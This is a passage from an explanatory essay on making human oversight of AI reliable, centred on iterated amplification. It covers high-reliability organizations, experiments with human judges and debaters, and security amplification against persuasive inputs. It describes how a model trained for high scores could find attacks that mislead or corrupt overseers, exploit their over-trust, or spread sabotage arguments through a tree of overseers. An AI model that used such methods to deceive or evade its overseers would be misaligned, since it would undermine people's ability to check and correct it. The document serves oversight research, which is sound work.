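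Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the Berkeley group's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

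Leveson and colleagues observe that both schools can claim such stories as evidence, since the stories may show either that the United States was lucky or that its defences held. They find faults in both theories. Perrow's theory predicts that aviation should be especially dangerous and mining less so, but airlines have a very good safety record and mines a poor one. Perrow conceded that he might have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly by how often it had accidents. Engineers can also choose how tightly to couple a system. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so they have time to correct a mistake before it causes a collision.

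A developer using iterated amplification could make a similar choice. A tree of overseers is loosely coupled, because it can wait while someone looks into a doubtful answer. Coupling tightens when training begins, because a model that learns from a bad answer carries the mistake into every copy. A team could hold each batch of answers for a month before training on it, to leave time for objections. Over ten rounds, this would add about ten months, which a developer with competitors might not accept.

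The Berkeley researchers observed organizations that rarely faced this conflict. Leveson and colleagues noted that an aircraft carrier in peacetime could postpone flights in bad weather with little harm. Its crew also had nearly complete technical knowledge of its equipment, which had undergone only a few major changes in almost 75 years. In iterated amplification, the overseers' main equipment is their assistants, which change every round and which nobody fully understands.

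Leveson and colleagues also object that researchers chose successful organizations and then looked for what they had in common, although less safe organizations may have the same habits. Roberts admits that most research in the field still works this way. She repeats a story about an American gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. One man always stood aside with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that he was holding the horses. Roberts thinks that carriers and power plants probably have similar leftover habits, and a team that copied everything it saw there would copy those too.

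The most important objection for overseers is that reliable parts can make an unsafe whole. NASA's *Mars Polar Lander* crashed in 1999 although no part had failed. Its legs unfolded during the descent and produced a signal, which was normal. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut off the engines, as its specification required. The plan to cancel the piano lessons behind Amina's back went wrong in the same way, so better checks on each worker would not have prevented it.

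### How people get used to warning signs

In January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which two rubber O-rings were meant to seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers had seen damage to these rings after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, that seemed to confirm their decision. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

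The backup ring also made the managers more confident. According to Leveson and colleagues, the managers believed the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the first ring failed, but the first ring's failure led the second to fail too.

Overseers could drift in the same way. Suppose their manual requires any spending plan to tell the user about every change immediately. One overseer approves a plan that leaves a trivial change for the weekly summary, and nobody complains. The next approves a monthly summary, which is only a little worse than the last exception. After a year, a plan that mentions a large change only in a footnote may look normal. Iterated amplification would worsen the drift, because assistants trained on the approved plans would propose more like them. To resist it, overseers should compare every plan with the original rule, not with the last exception.

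### Six missing warheads

In 2007, people at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota stopped doing existing checks. On 29 August, airmen took two pylons, each holding six cruise missiles, from a storage bunker and attached them to a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. None of the 12 missiles should have had a nuclear warhead, but all six on one pylon did.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, four groups should have checked what the missiles contained before the flight, but they did not follow the procedures. The last chance to find the mistake fell to an officer in the bomber's crew, who had to visually confirm that the missiles were the right ones. The officer inspected only the harmless pylon of the two.

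The bomber then flew across the country and sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew arrived to unload it. This crew followed its procedures and noticed the six nuclear warheads, which had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing.

The four groups presumably did not fail independently, because they all expected another routine delivery of unarmed missiles. General Larry Welch, who led an investigation for the Defense Department, also says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* that inspections of the units had narrowed until they no longer showed whether a unit was ready to operate.

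An overseer team could easily repeat this. If thousands of plans have turned out to be harmless, a checker may read only the first half of the next one and record that it is safe. The team could have its software pick a passage from anywhere in the plan and ask the checker to explain it. This would at least show whether the checker had read that far.

### Building AI into reliable organizations

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that in dangerous work, people and AI systems must together form a high-reliability organization. The AI systems should look for anomalies and near misses in their own behaviour and the team's. They should combine several different models, in case one contains a serious error, and know enough about people's expertise to send each problem to the right person.

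Dietterich also concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. His example is face recognition at 15 public events in Wales, where the police caught 234 wanted people but also received 2,451 false alarms, 91% of all alarms. Officers with time to check each alarm might cope with this, but an American officer using the same software in a body camera could not when facing an armed suspect. By this standard, a developer that cannot give its overseers time to follow up doubtful answers should not use their work to train a powerful model.

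His last proposal is more doubtful for iterated amplification. He wants AI systems to watch the human team for overconfidence or complacency, and to halt operations when they find either. Assistants that had learned from complacent overseers might treat complacency as normal. A hostile assistant could also target the most careful overseers by halting their work. A separately trained model that could call for a review, but not dismiss anyone's answer, would be safer.

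More recent work applies these ideas to AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors consider whether a company actively looks for hidden problems, as well as whether it has safety policies. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code for safety research that includes public audits and attempts to break systems, and compares it with Weick and Sutcliffe's principles.

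Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, they conclude from *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes that a company can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. Because they chose cases that ended badly, as the Berkeley group chose cases that went well, they can show that this happens but not how often. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating a safety culture as a component that a company can install. It argues that whether an organization sticks to a decision to stop depends on whether it has already accepted a short-term loss to avoid a larger disaster. A developer could apply this by deciding before training starts which findings would make it throw away a round of work.

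Designers can easily borrow the vocabulary of high-reliability organizations without adopting the practices. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system in which several AI models vote, and presents this as deference to expertise. Voting is closer to the opposite of what Weick and Sutcliffe mean by the term, because it lets two people who know little about buses overrule a former bus driver.

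### When a wrong answer looks right

Roberts lists Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organization, one of which is that people notice and criticize any decline in safety or service almost immediately. People would not notice an overseer's worst mistakes that quickly. If a tree gives too little weight to night-shift workers when comparing two transit designs, its answer may still be clear and well argued, and the city might build the worse design without anyone learning that a better answer was possible.

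Near-miss reports and the right to stop both depend on somebody noticing a problem. They help against careless mistakes and clumsy attacks, but do little about a convincing wrong answer. A short list of near misses may also mean either that overseers make few mistakes or that they recognize few. Dietterich says that high-reliability organizations treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. This attitude is sensible, but overseers who adopt it still need to know where to look.

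Deference to expertise can even make a convincing mistake harder to correct, because colleagues have less reason to examine an answer once the most respected overseer has approved it. This may have happened with Gleason at Cerro Grande.

Other practices help even if nobody notices the mistake at the time. If the team holds answers for a while before training on them, people can still raise late objections in time. If it keeps the assistants from earlier rounds, it can undo a mistake that it finds two rounds later. Regularly bringing in new people gives the team overseers who haven't yet come to see a bad rule as obvious. When separate teams check the same thing, like those that set a carrier's engines, their disagreement can reveal a problem even if each team's answer looks right by itself.

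The team could also re-examine a random sample of answers that everyone had approved. Suppose one in 200 of these answers contains a serious mistake, and a different group, spending four hours on each answer, would recognize half of these mistakes. The group would need to re-examine about 1,200 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would take one person well over two years, which is expensive but possible for a large developer. The group would also have to check the rules behind each answer, since any expert who recalculated Powell's rating from the scale on the internet would have obtained the same result.

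## What happened when people were put in the overseer's role?

A team can learn how often its overseers go wrong by re-examining the answers they approved, but only after it has hired and trained them. Small experiments can give an earlier indication. Since 2018, researchers have run such experiments by putting people in parts of the overseer's role, mostly on questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

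### Programming in ten-minute turns

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment from the autumn of 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and a shared page of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The players were much like Hugh's copies in the HCH tree, who each have little time and must leave something that others can use.

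The players solved four of the 40 problems they started. This result makes their performance look worse than it was, because they worked for 48 hours in total, an average of only 72 minutes per problem, and one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient when working in relay.

In the longest chain, forty-one players spent almost seven hours on one problem and failed, probably because a single line of code set a digit incorrectly. To find the mistake, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. Adding players did not help because each one had the same ten minutes.

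One participant recalled that reading the notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. This participant made the most progress when someone earlier had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An overseer's manual could require such a step in any unfinished answer. But longer explanations are not always better. Goldhaber and Evans mention a study in which passing on a theory of how a tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person stopped experimenting too early.

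### An honest expert and a malicious one

Ought also began by having people split up tasks and do them, but it found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. In March 2019 it switched to having people judge answers that others had written. In an example from Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a judge had to say what a critic thought of a music album but could read only 650 characters, far less than the whole review. Two experts who had read the review proposed different answers, one honest and one meant to trick the judge.

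The judge could ask up to six questions. The two experts gave competing replies to each one, and a new judge had to choose between them in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations from the review.

Ought had hoped players would discover good strategies by trying to win. They invented some strategies, but many worked only for music reviews or exploited details of the rules. Ought concluded that a few people with a background in probability and logic should work on strategies full time. This is some of the most direct evidence on Saunders's picture of Bob as a sensible worker without a manual. Even with rules, feedback and practice, people like Bob did not find a reliable method by themselves. But Ought's own staff also found this difficult, so the experiment did not show that a team like Alice's could write a manual that works.

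One strategy, from Christiano and Saunders, was to ask the experts how the judge should choose between the answers, then follow that procedure. The judge would need less preparation, but would have to choose between honest instructions and instructions written to deceive.

Skilled participants still made avoidable mistakes, such as misreading a question, so Ought planned to give each task to several people and take a vote. The trees of subquestions also remained too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought then let the two experts agree to explore a single path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake outside that path goes uncorrected unless the honest expert sees that it matters.

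### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) ran a simpler test with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An employee read a review and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, such as that the film took a progressive view of gender relations. The employee then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

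Each judge saw one step. Some saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. Others saw one smaller claim and its quotations. At least four judges assessed each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if their combined estimate was high enough at every step.

Judges who saw the main claim without any evidence could not tell true claims from false ones. Judges who saw the two-level arguments classified 34 of 49 claims correctly when their estimates were combined in the most favourable way. They accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose this method of combining estimates after seeing the results, and another reasonable method got fewer than 60% of the classifications right. The choice of method mattered so much because the judges often disagreed widely about the same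 step.

The rule that every step must pass also makes it hard for true claims to be accepted. The arguments averaged about four steps. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, an argument with four sound steps passes only about 66% of the time.

Ought examined the mistakes under an intermediate rule, which let nine false claims pass. In eight cases, the judges did not notice that part of the claim lacked evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

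The same rule rejected 12 true claims. In eight of these cases, the employee who built the argument had contributed to the failure, for example by choosing an ambiguous claim, so even perfect judges would have made some of these errors. To address the missing evidence, an overseer's manual could tell judges to find support for each part of a claim, but it would need other rules for the people who write the claims.

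Ought warns that its results may not apply to other claims, partly because the same employees wrote both the claims and the arguments. It hoped that deeper trees would work better, but did not show that two levels were better than one. It had stopped these experiments by the end of 2019 and turned to software for forecasters.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang, Christiano and colleagues came closer to iterated amplification by training a model on people's work. A program cut a book, usually a novel, into short passages. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, summarized each passage, then summarized groups of summaries until one summary covered the whole book.

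Paid workers trained the model by writing summaries or by choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. Someone judging the summary of a whole novel needed to read only the summaries one level below it. If every judge had read the book first, each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much.

Workers were told to judge a summary only against the text the model had received, and to allow for its length. This kept each task small, but it also let workers approve a mistake while following the instructions correctly. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A worker who later compared the chapter summary with the passage summaries would find the proposal in both and have no reason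 to object.

For the final test, two workers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% a 5, but on average the model did much worse than people. Whole books also scored clearly lower than any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level.

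The two workers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better. If two people independently make mistakes at the same rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 80% when e is about 11%. Some disagreements were surely matters of taste, but this apparent error rate is far above the 1% in Christiano's example, even though the workers were trained and had read the whole book.

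Splitting the work into a tree also let people trace a suspicious fact in the final summary back to the original passage. But the program decided how to divide each book, so the experiment could not test whether people avoid dangerous ways of splitting a question.

### Debates with changing rules

A judge who sees only part of a problem may do better if two debaters compete to point out what is missing. But in Irving and Askell's informal trial, a lay judge mistook the liar for the honest debater. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI held more debates between people in 2019, many about physics puzzles, and changed the rules as dishonest debaters found ways to win.

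At first, a dishonest debater could stay vague or keep changing the subject, so the team made debaters state explicit claims and focus on one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters could still use a word in one sense early on and another later. The team then added cross-examination, in which a debater could question a version of the opponent who had not seen the rest of the debate. An opponent who relied on two meanings of a word would probably give conflicting answers. Even then, a dishonest debater could give a long argument whose flaw neither side could locate, and this weakness was harder to fix.

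An overseer team could revise its manual in the same way, by paying people to defeat each new version. This would reveal only the tricks those people thought of, and a very capable AI system might think of others.

Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from one expert, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The experts were people who had read a story that the judges had not. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Errors by the honest debater caused nearly half of the judges' mistakes in debates, so better debaters might have helped.

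Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *FindTheFlaws* that later experiments with AI debaters also favoured debate over consultancy, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable. They add that this trend may break down on harder questions, and that most studies check only whether a judge reaches the right verdict. A judge who rejects a wrong answer about surgery because it is badly written gets full credit, but may accept the next wrong answer if it is well written. *FindTheFlaws* supplies test questions on which experts have marked the mistakes, so that researchers can also check a judge's reasons.

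Consultancy is also easy to beat, because nobody gains by trusting a consultant who lies half the time, whereas a real AI assistant is usually right. Judges know this, which may affect how they weigh what the assistant tells them.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) first revisited a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk with an AI model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that questioning the model closely had helped.

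Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. In the transcripts for factual exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. Participants did best when they sent no messages.

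This can produce impressive results. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those 40 and on the rest. The person alone would get about 55 right by guessing the other 60, and the model alone would get 70. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, together they get 40 + 42 = 82, although nobody has checked the model's reasoning. But if a better model also knows the answers to those 40 questions, the person adds nothing, and all the model's remaining mistakes get through.

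The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People may talk longer about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. In another part of the 2022 experiment, participants had five minutes to answer questions about stories too long to read in that time, and the length of the conversation had no clear relation to accuracy. This makes sense if people had little knowledge of their own to use, but it also means the strategy can't explain any gains on the stories.

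Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary study with 192 people. Each used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to help answer four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked with it were right 69% of the time, so they lost more by overruling its correct answers than they gained by correcting its mistakes. Another group also read the model's arguments for both answers and was right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

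### More research and more confidence

These participants had little time and could not check the model's statements against other sources. In their main study, Recchia and colleagues had 106 British freelancers each answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be right. They then saw the answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, which the researchers truthfully described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching online without other AI systems and gave a final estimate.

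Half of the freelancers also received guidance from GPT-4, which listed questions they could research to check its answer. The researchers expected this group to do better.

| Freelancers | Correct without guidance | Correct with guidance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 | 74% | 73% | 0.19 |
| First wave (67 people) | 74% | 72% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39 people) | 74% | 75% | 0.54 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the guidance had no effect. Overall, the difference was not significant. Guidance seems to have done slight harm in the first wave, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned to analyse the waves separately, so this may be due to chance.

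GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so the freelancers could have matched their own results by accepting every answer instead of doing a combined total of roughly 1,700 hours of research.

On average, however, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after looking for evidence, even when that answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One freelancer wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

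Finding no mistake is a good reason for more confidence only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose someone gives an answer a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose one wrong answer in ten. If the research finds no mistake, the chance should rise only to about 77%, because most wrong answers would also have survived. If the research would expose half of all wrong answers, the chance should rise to about 86%.

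Anyone who reasons this way will become slightly more confident in many wrong answers, but their average confidence in wrong answers will not rise. With research that exposes one mistake in ten, 90 of every 100 wrong answers would end up at 77% confidence and the other ten near zero, averaging about 69%. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Some of the rise might also have been a reasonable correction, if the freelancers had trusted GPT-4 too little at first.

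The freelancers' research was of some use, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. The guidance was also poor. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority, were likely to help a layperson find its mistakes.

The accuracy figures also allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes the freelancers caught. Those without guidance were right 74% of the time. If they accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers, they rejected only about 11% of its wrong ones. If they accepted 90% of the correct answers, they rejected about 26% of the wrong ones. Overseers who performed like these freelancers would catch far too few errors in the tree where each question has ten subquestions, because errors multiply there unless overseers stop more than nine in ten bad subanswers from doing damage.

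But the questions in such a tree should be much easier than questions about surgery or Lojban, at least for the people answering them. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, with lay judges and two possible answers, and that one can learn little from their results about scalable oversight in general (methods, including debate and iterated amplification, for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Expert judges or a full debate might do better. Everyone in the main study also saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so we can't tell from the study how well they would have done without seeing it.

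### When does an assistant improve judgement?

Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did better than either when people were better than the system, but people usually made the results worse when the system was better. A likely reason is that people who know more than the system can tell which of its suggestions to ignore.

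In iterated amplification, the assistants eventually know more than the overseer about most subquestions, so the overseer has to defer to them sometimes. This is compatible with the safety argument if the assistants are trustworthy. But an overseer who accepts whatever the assistants write no longer catches their mistakes.

Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind are studying how to prevent this. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers describes an AI assistant that searches for evidence and writes a report for raters, who decide whether another model's statements are true. The assistant checks facts better than the raters but worse than expert fact-checkers, and the researchers want to know whether the raters and the assistant together can match the experts.

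Bridgers looks separately at the cases where the assistant is right and those where it is wrong, because an overall improvement can hide a serious problem. Here is a made-up example in which the assistant is right about 85 of every 100 statements:

| Statements | Rater alone is right | Rater with assistant is right |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right (85) | 70% | 92% |
| Assistant is wrong (15) | 70% | 30% |
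| All (100) | 70% | 83% |

The assistant clearly helps raters on average, but when it is wrong, they do much worse than they would alone, which Bridgers calls a sign of over-trust. They also reject some of its correct reports, which suggests under-trust. Over-trust is probably the greater danger in training, since a model can learn to exploit it.

Bridgers's team is trying several ways of presenting the help. The report could leave out the assistant's verdict, show all the search results instead of only the ones it cites, or give arguments for more than one verdict. The form of the help could also depend on how confident the assistant is. Bridgers had no results to share at the time of the talk.

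A clear next step helped a programmer in the relay, who could write the code and see whether it ran. Research questions about surgery did little for Recchia's freelancers, who couldn't tell which questions mattered. These cases suggest that an assistant should give overseers something they can check for themselves, such as a quotation they can look up or a calculation they can repeat.

The freelancers gave an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer and still agreed with it too readily, so having overseers write down their own answer first seems too weak a precaution. A stronger version would have some overseers research the question before they see the assistant's answer. Others could first write down what they would expect to find if that answer were wrong, so that a search that found nothing would count for less. The team could test both methods by planting wrong answers among the assistant's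 correct ones and comparing the results with those of a rule that accepts every answer.

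## Can overseers be protected from inputs that reliably mislead them?

GPT-4's wrong answers misled many of the freelancers, although nobody had designed the answers to mislead. An input could do more harm if somebody designed it to mislead, or if a model learned to produce it because it misleads people. It might even be an attack that turns an honest overseer against the people they work for.

Christiano imagines copies of himself to explain why attacks need their own remedy. Suppose that on one day in a million he has an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification, which lets several agents outvote a hostile one, helps because the copies are very unlikely to have the urge on the same day. But if a clever argument persuades him that he ought to sabotage the work, ten copies of him who read it will all be persuaded and will vote for sabotage.

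An attack can also spread from one overseer to others. In the tree of 1,111 nodes, an overseer at the bottom who finds the argument convincing can repeat it in an answer. The argument then reaches the top if it convinces only three more people, one at each level above.

Christiano also counts threats and tricks as possible attacks, along with faults in the software that collects people's judgements. A model trained to seek high scores may find such attacks without any human attacker. A good imitation of an overseer will also fail on the same inputs as the overseer.

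### How persuasive are AI systems?

Current AI systems are already better than human experts at changing people's minds by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

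In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by about 21p, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

Hackenburg and colleagues also made an AI system write at human speed, in messages of about 55 words instead of almost 300. It was then no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. This suggests that limiting what people read gives some protection, but the short messages still moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

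None of this shows that such attacks exist, because changing someone's view of a policy is much easier than persuading a careful overseer to betray an employer. But it does mean a team can't show that an overseer would resist them by having skilled people argue with the overseer.

### Splitting an attack into harmless pieces

Security amplification is Christiano's name for combining overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. His idea is that a simple question leaves little room for an attack. "When did the Spanish flu begin?" can't contain an argument for sabotage the way a fifty-page report might. If a group splits every complicated question into simple ones, no member has to read anything complicated enough to be dangerous.

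This requires a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question, or query, at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability that he picks the question Q, then its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A complex question is one he would be unlikely to come up with. With logarithms to base 2, a question he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up with has a complexity of 10 bits, and one with a chance of about one in a million has a complexity of 20 bits.

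For security amplification to work, five things must hold:

1. The team has a procedure for splitting up questions.
2. It has a suitable measure of complexity.
3. Every question above some basic level of complexity, k₀, splits into strictly simpler ones.
4. Every question below that level is safe to show to an overseer.
5. A group behaves corrigibly as long as all its members do.

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. Christiano hopes that kᴬ is greater than k₀, so that the group can split anything as complex as an attack into pieces too simple to be attacks themselves. If so, the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on a member. A team could raise this complexity further by building groups out of groups, until nobody could feasibly find an attack.

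The third condition is plausible because the same small question comes up in many large ones. "When did the strike happen?" helps to answer whether the strike caused a bankruptcy, and also whether a new law caused the strike. Christiano supposes that half the time he picks a question by first choosing a larger one at random, then taking one of its subquestions. If each larger question has N subquestions, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the ones that lead to Q′, then

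µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Suppose every question has ten subquestions, and 1,000 questions, each with a probability of one in a billion, lead to the same subquestion. That subquestion's probability is at least 50 in a billion (1,000/20), which makes it at least 5.6 bits simpler than any of the 1,000 questions. With 20 or fewer such questions, the formula no longer guarantees that the subquestion is simpler. The question "Is the following fifty-page argument sound?", followed by the whole argument, would fail this test because hardly any other question leads to it.

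Attackers choose questions deliberately, so Christiano also measures how much selection they would need. Suppose a question would normally come up once in a billion times, but a model puts it in front of an overseer once in 1,000 times. That makes the question a million times as likely, which takes about 20 bits of selection.

Christiano was certain this was the wrong definition of complexity and expected to find a better one. Under any definition, the method can't help an overseer whose weakness is very simple. If the words "one more" were enough to turn someone hostile, he said, it would be fair to give up, because that person was never secure enough.

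### How many questions can a team test?

A team could test the fourth condition directly. Christiano imagines an overseer who is already careful, such as a thoughtful AI researcher whom the team has briefed on every danger it can think of. A person who generates a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about two million. He guesses that people who deliberately look for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as a random search would. One year of this work by ten people might therefore be as informative as trying 20 million to 2 billion random questions.

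So he thought a team could easily test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He would have been surprised if the team found one, and suspected that it could strengthen the overseer against any it did find. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and did not know where between the two attacks would start to appear. Ten people who together generate two million questions a year would need 5 × 10²³ years to generate 10³⁰.

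Testing a random sample of inputs is much weaker than testing every possible input. If 100 million random questions contain no attack, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 million questions are attacks, but an attacker will look for those. If overseers can only see 100 million different inputs, and the team has tried all of them, even a superhumanly persuasive system can't show overseers an input the team hasn't tested. At 30 seconds per input, 1,000 people could test the complete list in about five months.

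The team would still have to notice when an attack had worked. An overseer who has turned hostile might give a normal answer and wait for a better opportunity. Reviewers who read the same input to find out what happened might also fall for the attack.

### What a low-bandwidth overseer sees

Limiting overseers to a fixed set of possible inputs is called low-bandwidth oversight. The limit applies both to the question an overseer receives and to the answers that come back from other overseers. Saunders estimated how much each input could contain at the two sizes Christiano mentioned:

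| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any image in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The size limit allows typical English text to be longer than an arbitrary phrase, because much of the text is predictable. An overseer at the safer size could probably read the ten-word question "Which account settings limit card payments to $50 a week?" but not the longer request it came from.

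Christiano proposed a procedure called meta-execution to let a group deal with long messages anyway. Overseers pass each other references to pieces of a message that they have not read. For example, one overseer might receive "the sentence with the list of words [x]", where [x] stands for other overseers who have each seen one word and can answer questions about it. By asking more questions, the group may work out that the sentence attributes some property to some person, without any member reading the whole sentence.

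Christiano considers an imaginary overseer who turns hostile on seeing, or even thinking of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, nobody has to see the three words together. An attacker would instead have to create a situation in which an overseer happens to think of the phrase, and overseers could make this harder by choosing their words partly at random.

Arguments that are more convincing than they deserve to be are harder to guard against. Overseers could check separately whether each conclusion follows from its premises, instead of judging the whole argument by whether it convinces them. But a bad argument might still seem sound when they examine why it convinced them, and again when they examine that examination. Further rounds of security amplification would not make such an argument any harder for an attacker to find. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible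 example, and he wasn't sure that an argument which survived so much scrutiny should count as an attack.

He published this proposal in 2016 and later added a note that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. He had already warned that even if overseers could work this way, it would be hard to tell whether doing so made them more secure.

### Skills that people can't put into words

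Some skills can't be split up, and Wei Dai gave translation as an example. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence but may be unable to explain how, so they can't break the task into smaller steps for other people.

Christiano proposes splitting such tasks anyway and accepting worse results. No translator would look at a whole sentence, and after enough rounds the group might not know French at all and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

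He thinks this may be acceptable if the group can still learn how to use outside sources, including human experts. The group could, for instance, send the sentence to a professional translator and consider how far to trust the result. But the translation might contain an attack, so the group would have to weigh its usefulness against that risk.

Whether such a group could become arbitrarily capable depends on how many skills cannot be split into small steps. Christiano tried a game in which two debaters make claims about an image, such as that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. They support each claim with simpler ones until the disagreement comes down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds he believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a group could therefore recognize images in small steps. One reader replied that this works only if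 people can say what distinguishes two things. Most of us can tell apart two people who look alike without being able to list how their faces differ.

The most serious loss would be the ability to notice a harmful request, such as the one behind Tomas's question about account settings. If people recognize harm partly the way they recognize faces, low-bandwidth oversight protects overseers from attacks but also removes some of the judgement they are consulted for.

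### More to read or less?

Saunders compares this design with high-bandwidth oversight, in which an overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for a task and can read as much as time allows. The overseer mainly needs to be trying to help. Developers could build some version of high-bandwidth oversight today and leave many hard questions to the overseers' common sense. But one corrupted overseer can easily corrupt others, and every copy developers add increases the chance that one becomes corrupted.

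Low-bandwidth oversight needs far more preparation. Researchers have to work out in advance how to split tasks safely, as they do for the manual, but into much smaller pieces. They also have to write down how to approach unsettled philosophical questions.

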